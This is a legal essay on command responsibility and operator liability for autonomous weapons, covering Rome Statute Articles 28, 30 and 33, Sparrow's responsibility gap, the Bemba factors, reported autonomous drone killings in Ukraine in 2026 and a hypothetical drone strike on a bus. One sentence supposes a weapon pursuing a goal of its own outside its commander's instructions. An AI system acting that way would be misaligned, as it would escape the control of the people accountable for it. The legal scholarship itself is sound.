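# Command responsibility and operator liability when the subordinate is a machine

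## What a human subordinate's accountability does

A court can convict both the soldier who carried out an unlawful order in war and the superior who gave it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, it can also convict a superior who gave no such order but failed to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. These rules developed around chains of command made up entirely of people.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, can select and attack targets without further human action. It may do work that a soldier would otherwise have done, and in that sense it is a machine subordinate, though the phrase has no legal meaning. No court can punish the machine, and the threat of a trial has no effect on it. One response is to place liability higher up. The candidates are the deploying commander, who authorises the system's use in an operation; the operator, who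 launches or supervises it or approves its actions; and the developer, meaning the company, and the people in it, that designs, trains or supplies it. Whether this upward liability can make up for the loss of the soldier's own liability depends on what the soldier's liability did, which includes more than punishment.

### From asking to refusing

A soldier must normally obey orders. *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders* (Sergio, 2026), a paper on Italian military law, counts the superior's power to give orders and the subordinate's duty to carry them out among the rules on which the efficiency of armed forces depends. But according to teaching material from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), soldiers must refuse a command that they believe to be unlawful. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order commits a war crime if he or she knew the circumstances that made it unlawful,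 or should reasonably have known them. The same material acknowledges that refusing an order is much harder than teaching soldiers to refuse.

A soldier who doubts an order can do several things short of refusing it. The mildest is to ask for clarification, such as which house is meant and whether the lieutenant knows that a family lives upstairs. The soldier can also object, giving a reason but leaving the decision to the superior, or report the order to a higher officer or a legal adviser. Graded dissent here means this whole range of responses, from asking a question to refusing. Asking a question takes a few seconds and requires only a doubt, but refusing can lead to a court martial if the order turns out to have been lawful, so a soldier should be fairly sure the order is unlawful before refusing it.

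### Article 33 and the manifestly unlawful order

Legal views on how far an order excuses the person who obeys it have shifted repeatedly, as Garraway (1999) shows in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*. In 1906, Oppenheim's standard treatise on international law held that commanders alone were responsible for violations they had ordered. After the First World War, a German court ruled in the *Llandovery Castle* case that subordinates could assume an order was legal and had no obligation to question it, unless everybody, including the accused, knew that it was against the law. The Nuremberg Charter of 1945 removed the defence but kept orders as a possible ground for a lighter sentence. The judges in the later *Hostage* case were still willing to protect a subordinate who did not know that an order was illegal and could not reasonably have known.

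The present rule for the International Criminal Court (ICC) is Article 33 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. In the official text published by the International Criminal Court, a person who commits a crime under orders remains criminally responsible unless all of the following hold:

- the person had a legal obligation to obey the order;
- the person did not know that the order was unlawful;
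- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the excuse of superior orders is in effect limited to war crimes. Even for war crimes, it is hard to establish. Garraway points out that an official who would only lose a job by refusing is not under the legal obligation to obey that the excuse requires, and so cannot rely on it.

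Under Article 33, the defence of superior orders depends largely on whether the order was "manifestly" unlawful. The Jerusalem court that tried Adolf Eichmann wrote of unlawfulness that flies "like a black flag above the order given". Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German foreign ministry, quotes the phrase in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium* and describes Article 33 as an awkward compromise. Some delegations wanted no defence of superior orders. Others, chiefly the United States, worried about soldiers who must judge an order in the confusion of war.

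The ICC first dealt with the article in three pages of its 822-page judgment on Al Hassan, who had worked for the armed group Ansar Dine in Timbuktu. The judges read it narrowly. They limited the defence to people who commit a crime themselves, which excludes those who only assist. They also held that an order to commit a war crime is manifestly unlawful whenever the same conduct is a crime against humanity. Langmack finds both points badly reasoned. On the court's reading, a soldier who arranges supplies for an unlawful attack from a distant command centre cannot plead orders, though that soldier may be least able to see what is wrong with it.

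Many orders fall short of the "black flag" standard of manifest unlawfulness, and their lawfulness depends on facts. Garraway gives the example of the ban on bullets that expand in the body. Few private soldiers could tell from looking at their ammunition that the ban covers it. Targeting orders often raise the same problem. An order to destroy the truck at the crossroads may be lawful or unlawful depending on who is in the truck. A soldier in this position has little ground for refusing but good reason to ask. However, Article 33 weakens the legal incentive to ask, because ignorance is one of its conditions and a calculating soldier could therefore prefer not to find out. The ICRC's formula leaves less room for that because it also covers what the soldier should reasonably have known.

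### Four functions of the subordinate's liability

When an officer orders a sergeant to fire on a house, the sergeant could go to prison for obeying if the order is unlawful. That risk matters at several points, most of them before anyone fires.

Punishment comes last in time. If the attack was a crime and the sergeant who pulled the trigger has no excuse, prosecutors can charge the sergeant, whatever happens in the case against the officer.

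The prospect of a trial also gives the sergeant a motive to question the order before acting on it. Conscience and training can do the same, and in a good unit they may be the main reasons soldiers question orders. Fear of prosecution still affects soldiers who have little conscience or training.

When the sergeant does ask, the officer gets information that may be new, for example that there are children's clothes on the washing line. The officer can then call off the attack, and can no longer claim ignorance if it goes ahead. The sergeant can also testify afterwards to what both of them knew.

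The officer needs the sergeant's cooperation, too. A sergeant with nothing new to report can still stop or delay the shot by refusing, and an officer who plans a massacre has to find enough people willing to take part. Personal liability strengthens this check because subordinates may be punished even if they were following orders.

Other arrangements supply some of the functions of a human subordinate's accountability without the rest. A surveillance camera sends information to a commander but has no motives. A two-key launch control requires a second person's cooperation even if neither keyholder thinks about being tried in court.

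### The accountability gap

Most of the philosophical debate is about punishment, or blame more broadly. An accountability gap exists when a machine causes a harm that a human agent would have answered for, and no one can fairly or lawfully be made to answer for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) is the best-known early statement of the problem.

Matthias starts from the principle that responsibility requires control: people must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual, which specifies what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. This division of responsibility breaks down when machines learn during use. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from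 its own camera images which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it had gathered on Mars. By Matthias's principle, nobody had enough control to be responsible for the accident.

The example assumes a machine that keeps learning after deployment. Ayeza Areej, in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, notes that most AI systems are static, meaning they learn from fixed data and developers can test them before anyone uses them. The people who tested and approved a static weapon bear more responsibility than Matthias's programmer, though tests will never cover every situation the weapon may face.

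The military version of the argument comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no malfunction and no confusion in its orders. A human pilot would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow then reasons as follows:

1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. To accept less is to treat the enemy like vermin, and without identifiable culprits nobody could prosecute war crimes.
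2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. If they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, those who sent it into battle took on the risk. And the more the system acts on its own experience, the less its designers could predict or control, much as parents lose control of children who have left home.
3. The commanding officer is responsible as long as the weapon resembles long-range artillery, since whoever orders the guns to fire accepts that some shells will stray. Once a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and blaming the officer becomes unfair.
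4. The machine is not responsible either. Responsibility implies that punishment could be appropriate, and punishment has to make its object suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but that would not be punishment if the robot felt nothing.
5. Since nobody can justly bear responsibility, it is unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow likens these machines to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them, yet are not fit to bear the blame. He does not expect human approval of each strike to solve the problem for long, because fast combat and jammed radio links create pressure to remove that approval. He also sees a version of the problem in what are now called decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions for a human to approve or reject. A pilot who fires because a display has marked an aircraft as hostile is already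 relying on the machine's judgement.

The claim about the commander is the weak point. Sparrow grants that the autonomous weapons of his day remained comparable to other long-range weapons, and he gives no test for when a machine stops being comparable. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that soldiers do not act purely for their own ends in war, so if shifting blame away from commanders required that kind of independence, no soldier could ever have shifted it.

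Schieman's main case is Steven Green, an American private who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old Iraqi girl and shot her parents and sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill, and his unit kept him on duty. Green's guilt does not reduce the unit's. By the same reasoning, an officer who deploys a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is to blame for what it does. Schieman's reply is persuasive when there were warnings, as there were about Green. It is less persuasive when no test or report foreshadowed the harm, because the commander may have done nothing wrong, and it is not obvious who should bear the share of blame that a soldier would have carried.

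### What a machine lacks and what engineers can build in

A machine cannot be punished as a soldier can, and no design choice will change that for the foreseeable future. Sparrow allows that a machine capable of real suffering might be punishable. But such a machine would be a moral person, and its destruction would matter as much as the death of the soldier it was built to spare.

A drone lacks motive for a similar reason. It has no liberty or career to lose. Engineers can retrain its software after a bad strike, and it may perform better afterwards, but this is repair rather than punishment. They can also program it to send a query whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, but it has no stake in the answer. Somebody else chooses that threshold, and a unit that finds the queries tiresome may be able to lower it so that the drone asks less often.

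Supplying information is the easiest function to build into a machine. A drone can carry cameras, estimate its own uncertainty and keep an exact record, and it has no motive to slant a report to please a superior. But it needs a working link and a person to receive what it sends. Gerald Mako warns in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that weapons operating without a data link may leave no operator logs or video feeds, making it hard for investigators to establish what happened. Training also limits what a drone can report, since software trained only to detect vehicles will not identify a school.

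Machines can only partly reproduce the check that comes from a commander needing subordinates' cooperation. Engineers can prevent a weapon from firing inside a protected area, or require a second human to confirm each attack. But whoever specifies such a restriction decides when it applies, and whoever controls the software may be able to remove it. Each of the thirty people in a platoon can refuse for their own reasons, whereas if a thousand drones run the same program, one change to it removes the restriction from all of them.

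### Two reported attacks

News reports published in 2026 describe two attacks in which software reportedly made the final choice of target. The earlier attack took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, but became public only on 10 June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal, ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) puts the death toll at two or more. The account relies on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

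The evidence for the other attack is better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of this and similar drones and found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer was unencrypted, and on it the experts found terrain images and code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

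They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where the software was to pick out a final target such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone instead failed to get around a nearby building and blew up beside it. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The technical findings come from the Ukrainian side, and the wreckage the newspaper's reporters photographed came from two other drones.

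Neither attack is a clear example of an accountability gap. The reported dead near Chasiv Yar were enemy soldiers, who can ordinarily be attacked under the law of war. In Zaporizhzhia, somebody chose a gas station as the destination, and a prosecutor could begin with that person. Castellanos-Jankiewicz still sees a difficulty because international criminal law generally requires intent, and the operators had selected a category of target rather than a specific victim.

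### The bus case

This hypothetical case has fewer human choices of that kind to rely on. A commander authorises a drone to attack military vehicles in a five-kilometre box for two hours, and an operator launches it. The drone sends a low-confidence notice, nobody answers, and it then destroys a civilian bus.

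## Whether command responsibility can cover a machine subordinate

Command responsibility can hold superiors liable even if they gave no unlawful order, so lawyers who want someone held responsible for a machine's attack have tried to apply it to the officer in charge of the machine. Masoud Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a tribunal held liable for failing to prevent atrocities by his troops.

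### The elements of the doctrine

The doctrine entered treaty law in 1977 with Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under the ICRC's *Article 86* (1977), superiors face criminal or disciplinary penalties for a subordinate's breach of the rules if they knew of it, or had information from which they should have concluded that it was happening or about to happen, and did not do everything feasible to stop it. According to an ICRC factsheet, Article 87 requires commanders to prevent grave breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, to suppress them and report them to the authorities.

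The Protocol places obligations on states. For an individual on trial at the ICC, the rule is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, whose text the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law* reproduces. Lawyers usually divide it into three elements:

- a superior-subordinate relationship, in which the superior has effective control over the forces concerned;
- knowledge, which may be actual (the commander knew that the forces were committing crimes or about to) or constructive (the commander should have known);
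- a failure to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to pass the matter to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

The forces must also have committed crimes within the court's jurisdiction as a result of the commander's failure to exercise proper control. The knowledge requirement is stricter for civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. This difference matters for proposals to treat a software company's staff as commanders.

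Many national courts apply similar rules. The Case Matrix Network, which supports war crimes prosecutions, counted at least 16 ICC member states that had adopted all or many of Article 28's requirements for military commanders. It also counted at least 50 other states with various provisions for punishing commanders.

### Effective control and the Bemba case

Effective control is the material ability to prevent or punish a subordinate's crimes. The ICC examined it at length in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose Congolese militia killed, raped and looted in the neighbouring Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The trial judges convicted him in 2016. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) quotes the ten factors the judges treated as signs of effective control. The table summarises these factors and applies each one to an armed drone.

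| Factor in the Bemba trial judgment | Applied to an armed drone |
|---|---|
| The commander's official position and actual tasks | Fits, since it describes the commander |
| Power to give orders | Fits, in the form of mission settings |
| Ability to make sure that forces follow orders | Fits as far as the software is reliable |
| Ability to move units or change the command structure | Fits: the commander can assign the drone to another unit |
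| Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members, and to open investigations | Fits in part: the commander can replace a drone or investigate a failure, but not promote or discipline it |
| Authority to send forces into combat and withdraw them | Fits while the data link works |
| Independent access to weapons and communications | The drone is itself one of the weapons |
| Control over finances | Fits poorly: a drone needs maintenance but draws no pay |
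| Ability to represent the forces in negotiations | No equivalent |
| Public standing as a representative of the movement's ideology | No equivalent |

About half of the factors that indicate a commander's control apply fairly easily to machines. The weapons factor makes it harder to call a drone a subordinate, because the Bemba judgment treats a commander's access to weapons as evidence of control over the people who fight with them, not over the weapons themselves.

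In 2018 the appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two, mainly because they rejected the finding that he had failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020), the ruling requires judges to consider the scale of the crimes, the reliability of the available evidence, and the limits on what a distant commander can do. Poor results do not prove that the measures were inadequate. The shortcomings must have been serious, and the commander must have known about them and had the practical means and authority to correct them.

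This ruling would help an officer who uses a drone with faulty software. Suppose the drone confuses buses with troop carriers and only the manufacturer can retrain it. The officer could still keep the drone on the ground, so a prosecutor would have to build the case on the officer's failure to do that rather than on the failure to retrain it.

### The case for a machine subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias write about autonomous cyber weapons, software that selects and attacks targets in computer networks. Most of their argument applies equally to drones. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. The facility was not connected to the internet, so whoever released the worm could not communicate with it afterwards. They turn to command responsibility because direct liability usually requires intent or knowledge, and a commander may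 have neither when a weapon chooses its own targets in a changing environment.

Buchan and Tsagourias begin with what makes a soldier a subordinate. Soldiers make their own decisions, but within a system of command and control, which comprises the people, equipment, procedures and legal authority through which commanders plan, direct, supervise and correct operations. An autonomous weapon operates within the same system, though its commander controls it by technical means rather than the personal and institutional means used with soldiers. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that a commander's relationships with soldiers and with autonomous weapons are analogous, and that most of the Bemba factors apply to both.

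Whether a commander has effective control depends on the weapon. A commander probably has effective control over a weapon that can attack only listed targets for a limited time, under live supervision and with a working abort command. Effective control is doubtful if the weapon acts too fast for anyone to follow, or operates inside a closed network, as Stuxnet did. A malfunction is arguably not disobedience, because a machine that misreads its data is still carrying out the order. But if a weapon pursued a goal of its own outside the commander's instructions, the commander would lack effective control and command responsibility could not arise.

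Zamani worries that the "should have known" standard may be unrealistic, since commanders often lack the technical expertise to foresee what an autonomous weapon will do. Buchan and Tsagourias do not accept technical ignorance as an excuse. They read Article 28 as a negligence standard that requires commanders to seek out information, including about the limits of their weapons. A commander should know that a weapon is dangerous if it mistook a civilian network for a military one during an exercise, or if security companies have reported a defect. A commander who declines an available software update that would make the weapon better at recognising civilian networks may also be at fault. Buchan and Tsagourias concede that no reasonable commander can foresee everything an adaptive weapon might do, but this concession is limited because a reasonable commander would not use an untested or unpredictable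 weapon in the first place.

The measures required of a commander can also be applied fairly well to machines. Before an attack, the commander can insist on testing, limit the weapon's area and operating time, and load a list of protected targets. During the attack, the commander can have the weapon recoded or switched off. If the weapon is out of reach inside an enemy network, Buchan and Tsagourias suggest the commander may even have to warn the enemy. The Bemba trial judges defined "repress" with verbs such as "subdue" and "restrain", so repressing a crime does not necessarily require punishment. A commander who withdraws a defective weapon until engineers have repaired it could satisfy that definition.

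The hardest requirement is that the subordinate must have committed a crime. Most crimes consist of an outward act, such as an attack on civilians, and mens rea, the mental element. Buchan and Tsagourias first consider whether a machine could have mens rea. Under Article 30, a person has knowledge when he or she is aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. A weapon's sensors register circumstances, they argue, and its programming may include the fact that a strike will destroy the target. They prefer a simpler answer, which is that the outward act is enough. Their reasons are these:

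1. A commander need not know the details of a crime or who committed it. If nobody has to identify the perpetrators, nobody can establish what they were thinking. The duty to prevent a crime also arises before the crime is complete.
2. International courts have applied command responsibility to every way of taking part in a crime, and to crimes that were begun but never completed.
3. If a soldier with a severe mental impairment kills civilians, the soldier may escape conviction, but a commander who could have prevented the killing does not.
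4. Command responsibility punishes commanders for neglecting their own duty. The subordinate's guilt is therefore beside the point.

The argument depends heavily on the last reason, which is contested. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in the Halilović case, holding that a commander is not responsible as though he had committed the crime himself. But Article 28 makes commanders responsible *for* the crimes of their forces, and the Bemba trial judges read it as a form of liability for those crimes.

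### Control over tools and control over people

Alessandra Spadaro rejects the comparison between weapons and soldiers. Commanders can withdraw an autonomous weapon, replace it or restrict it to a certain area, but they can do the same with artillery, which nobody considers a subordinate. In Spadaro's view, control over a tool differs in kind from control over a person, whatever the tool can do by itself. The laws of war impose duties on the person who fires a weapon, not on the weapon.

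She gives two practical reasons why the difference matters. Commanders train soldiers on the assumption that they have the common sense and basic morality to apply a general rule to a situation no instructor foresaw. Commanders also delegate authority down the ranks, and at each level a responsible person takes over part of the duty. An officer who hands a decision to a machine has not passed that duty to anyone.

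People may nevertheless come to see such weapons as agents. Spadaro cites a study in which staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone. The finding concerns perception, and she rightly gives it no legal weight.

Spadaro also argues from the duty to punish. A superior must punish crimes or refer them to someone who can, but a commander cannot punish a drone or refer it to anyone who could. Since effective control means the ability to carry out a superior's duties, she concludes that a commander who can never perform some of those duties toward a drone does not have effective control over it.

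A commander's inability to punish a machine may not rule out command responsibility. The Bemba trial judges defined effective control as the ability to prevent or repress crimes *or* submit the matter to the authorities. A commander who can prevent a drone's attack but cannot punish the drone arguably meets that definition. Article 28 also requires only measures within the commander's power. The inability to punish still matters after an attack, because a commander who learns of a massacre too late to stop it can have soldiers arrested but can only prevent a drone's next attack.

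### The missing crime

Spadaro's objection about the crime is harder to answer. Command responsibility is derivative, so a superior is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime or was about to. In her view, the crime must include a mental element as well as an outward act, and a machine cannot supply the mental element.

She has a good reply to the example of the mentally impaired soldier. Some legal systems distinguish between a justification, such as self-defence, which makes an act lawful, and an excuse, such as mental illness, which leaves the act unlawful but frees the person from blame. When a subordinate has only an excuse, a superior can still be liable for failing to prevent the act. But an excuse is an exception for someone who can normally be guilty. A machine can never form the mental element of a crime, so treating its condition as an excuse would make the exception apply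 in every case.

The wording of the Rome Statute supports Spadaro's position. Under Article 25, someone can commit a crime "through another person" even if that other person is not criminally responsible. The drafters evidently knew how to make an intermediary's innocence irrelevant, but they included no such words in Article 28. Article 25 also still requires the intermediary to be a person. If the laws of war do not bind weapons, a weapon cannot commit the subordinate's "breach" that Article 86 of the Protocol refers to, even though "breach" seems broader than "crime".

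The outward-act theory would also change the law for human units. Suppose a tired gunner honestly mistakes an ambulance for an armoured car and destroys it. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it negates the mental element, so the gunner may have committed no crime. If the outward act were enough, the gunner's commander could still be guilty of a war crime for failing to notice how tired the gunner was. Some people might welcome that result, but it would greatly extend the doctrine.

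Spadaro argues that command responsibility depends on the subordinate's own liability and cannot replace it, and I think this is the better account of the present law. If a machine replaces the soldier who could have been guilty, there is no soldier's crime for which the superior can be liable.

### Digital subordinates

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to adapt the doctrine anyway. They focus on decision-support systems, especially two that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Gospel helps identify buildings as targets, and Lavender scores individual Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. According to press reports they cite, Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 men and was wrong in up to ten percent of cases, and analysts often spent only about twenty seconds checking each name.

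Scharf and Bazzy propose that the law treat such systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to ensure that the system's design, testing and updates comply with the laws of war. The duty to intervene would require live monitoring and the means to override the system. The duty to discipline would shift to the people behind the system, because the software is not sentient and does not make decisions autonomously. Developers, procurement officers and operators would count as de facto commanders, each with authority over a different layer of the system. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, under which prosecutors would not have to prove fault. They also want to avoid a new treaty, since negotiations might weaken the existing ones.

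Disciplining humans avoids the absurdity of punishing software, but it does not answer Spadaro's point about the crime. If an analyst approves a name from Lavender knowing that the man is a civilian, the analyst is a human subordinate who has committed a crime, and the ordinary doctrine applies without any digital subordinate. If the analyst honestly believes the system, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, and calling the software a subordinate does not supply the missing intent. Scharf and Bazzy themselves recognise that the analyst's reliance on bad data may be a reasonable mistake of fact.

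Scharf and Bazzy's account of developers also conflicts with the case law on control. They point out that people far from the battlefield can have more influence over the choice of targets than a field officer. But as Buchan and Tsagourias note, courts have consistently held that influence, however strong, is not effective control. A programmer usually does not decide when to launch the weapon, what to attack or when to recall it. Buchan and Tsagourias are willing to call a weapon a subordinate, but their view of who can be its commander is much narrower than Scharf and Bazzy's. They would count an outside programmer as a commander only in very exceptional cases of joint control, and they exclude manufacturers and developers altogether.

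The proposal gives criminal courts no power to convict anyone, but it is more useful as a description of what commanders ought to do. An officer who thinks of Lavender as a new, unproven staff member might check its recommendations more carefully, which is a reason to change training manuals.

### The ban on analogy

Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret the definition of a crime strictly and to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused, and it bars them from extending the definition by analogy. Buchan and Tsagourias describe the relationship between commander and weapon as "analogous" to the one between commander and soldier, and Scharf and Bazzy use the same word.

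I do not see a reading of the statute under which either proposal avoids Article 22's protection of the definitions of crimes. A defender could reply that Article 28 describes a way of being liable for crimes and does not define one. But if command responsibility is liability for someone else's crime, the prosecutor still has to prove that crime, including its mental element, which judges may not stretch to fit a machine. If it is a separate offence of neglecting a duty, as Buchan and Tsagourias prefer, then Article 28 does define a crime, and judges would have to read the words "forces" and "subordinates" strictly. Neither word ordinarily refers to equipment.

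States could instead change the law openly, by amending the Rome Statute or concluding a new treaty. They could also revise their military manuals and penal codes in the hope that customary international law would follow. Spadaro mentions Peter Margulies and Neha Jain among the scholars who have proposed new versions of the doctrine that allow for some form of machine criminality.

Spadaro doubts that such a change is necessary or useful. It would make whoever was nominally in control of a weapon liable for negligence even though no human subordinate had committed a crime, which conflicts with the principle of no punishment without fault. Article 28 already allows a military commander to be convicted on the basis of what they should have known, but their negligence must concern a crime that someone else committed, normally with intent. Without that requirement, a careless officer could be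 labelled a war criminal for what was in substance an accident. A separate offence of negligently supervising a weapon, with a lower penalty, would be fairer, but legislators would have to create it, and it would apply only to later attacks.

### What commanders still owe

None of this affects a commander's responsibility for human subordinates. An operator who deliberately sends an autonomous drone into a crowded market has committed a crime, and a superior who knew of the plan and did nothing is liable under Article 28 in the ordinary way. The same holds for the superior of a programmer who has committed a war crime through the weapon's design, though a prosecutor would find that case much harder to prove.

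The duty to prevent crimes also requires commanders to take several measures before any attack. The Bemba trial judges mentioned training in the laws of war, obtaining reports on whether operations were lawful, and planning operations to reduce the risk of crimes. Spadaro applies these measures to autonomous weapons. Operators should learn how a weapon works, how it may malfunction and how to switch it off. Commanders need to understand it well enough to judge whether a particular use is lawful. They can set the level of autonomy for each mission and should collect reports on earlier attacks so engineers can correct faults.

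In *Command Responsibility*, the US Army lawyer Matthew Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a human would. Its commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians away. Closer to a town, the commander might also need no-fire zones or a human supervisor. If the enemy might jam the link to that supervisor, the commander should be able to instruct the weapon in advance to stop attacking when it loses contact. In Miller's view, commanders must at least be able to understand a weapon's limits, restrict where and when it operates, and investigate it when it does something unexpected.

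Commanders can breach their duties under the laws of war without being guilty of a war crime. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* warns against confusing those duties with criminal liability at the ICC, since the duties go further. An officer who sends untrained operators on a mission may deserve a reprimand or dismissal even if nobody has committed a crime.

Commentators disagree more about what happens after a first mistake. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the law professor Chris Jenks imagines a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one that each mistake a school for an enemy command post. The commander learns of both errors but sends both aircraft out again, and they keep attacking the wrong buildings. Jenks would hold the commander criminally liable once further violations were foreseeable and the commander could have stepped in. Miller takes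 a similar view. He compares a first, unforeseeable error to a stray satellite-guided bomb, which is tragic but probably not a violation, and argues that a commander who ignores repeated errors can no longer call them unforeseeable.

Spadaro agrees that a first error puts commanders on notice, and that they may then have to take the weapon out of service. But in her view, command responsibility still requires a human subordinate who later uses the faulty weapon with the mental element of a war crime. Foreseeability in Jenks's example satisfies only the knowledge element. If the pilot and the operator both make honest mistakes on the second mission, there may still be no crime by a subordinate. A commander who sent them out fully aware of the danger looks more like a direct perpetrator than a negligent supervisor.

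### The elements applied to the bus

In the bus case, a drone destroyed a civilian bus after nobody answered its low-confidence notice. The commander who authorised the attack was plainly the operator's superior, but a prosecutor relying on that relationship would have to show that the operator committed a crime. The operator launched a weapon against military vehicles and, on the known facts, did not intend or expect it to hit a bus. Without more evidence, there is no crime by the operator for which the commander could bear command responsibility, however careless the commander may have been.

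Buchan and Tsagourias would allow the prosecutor to treat the drone as the subordinate. The destruction of the bus would be the outward act. The five-kilometre box and the two-hour limit are evidence of control. The open link is too, if a reply to the notice could have stopped the attack, but it is weak evidence if the drone fired a second after sending the notice. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the commander knew or should have known of the danger, which depends partly on whether an unread notice counts as knowledge.

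The measures element would then be the easiest to argue. The commander could have assigned someone to watch for notices, or ordered that the drone hold its fire until it received an answer. Both steps would have taken little effort and were probably within the commander's authority, so even the standard from Bemba's appeal would offer little protection to an officer who knew that nobody was watching. The prosecutor would also have to link the omission to the bus. The judges in Bemba's case disagreed about how strong the link must be, and some of them thought that Article 28 does not require one. Here the link seems strong if an order to hold fire would have saved the passengers.

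The commander could well be convicted under this approach. Spadaro's view is that a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so the case would end much earlier.

The two approaches would lead to the same result if the operator had read the notice, recognised the bus on the camera and deliberately let the attack continue. The operator would then have committed a war crime. The commander would be liable for failing to prevent it if he or she knew or should have known what the operator was about to do and could have intervened. A commander who learned of it only afterwards would have to report the operator. On the original facts, there is nobody to report, and a prosecutor would have to consider whether authorising or launching the drone was itself a crime.

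## Liability of the commander who deploys and the operator who launches

A prosecutor who drops the argument that the drone is a subordinate can treat it as a weapon, like a rifle or a mine, and charge the people who used it. The case then depends mainly on what the commander intended or knew when authorising the attack, and what the operator intended or knew when launching it.

Even this approach requires an act by the accused, although mens rea is the greater obstacle to liability. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites the international lawyer Paola Gaeta's doubt about whether an attack caused by an AI failure is the user's act. The doubt seems weaker when the user released the drone in the area where it struck. Similarly, a person who lays a mine has committed an act even though they do not choose who steps on it.

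### Intent and knowledge

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is guilty only if he or she acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the ICC's appeal judges took this awareness to mean virtual certainty. An officer who thinks a drone might hit civilians falls well short of that standard.

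The most obvious charge is the war crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilians. The crime does not require a death, but the attacker must have made civilians the object of the attack. Bo cites a 2008 decision in which ICC judges required direct intent for this crime. On a strict reading, an attacker who aims at a tank and is certain that the blast will also kill a family has not committed this crime.

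That attacker may be guilty of a different war crime, launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The prosecutor need not prove that the attacker wanted the harm, but must prove that the attacker expected it. This is difficult if the weapon chose the target an hour after launch.

Error rates make knowledge harder to define. Suppose tests show that a drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in one attack out of a thousand. Before any single attack, the commander can be almost sure that this will not happen. Over 5,000 attacks, the chance of at least one such mistake is above 99 percent, so a commander who authorises the whole campaign knows that the drones will almost certainly attack civilians. A prosecutor would struggle to use this knowledge to prove intent for a particular strike. By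 the same reasoning, every air commander who runs a long campaign with bombs that occasionally miss would be a war criminal.

### Recklessness and the Galić judgment

Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The leading judgment on recklessness in attacks on civilians concerns Stanislav Galić, who from 1992 to 1994 commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo. Its snipers and gunners killed civilians who were queuing for water or watching a football match. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Galić in 2003, and the appeal judges raised his sentence from 20 years to life.

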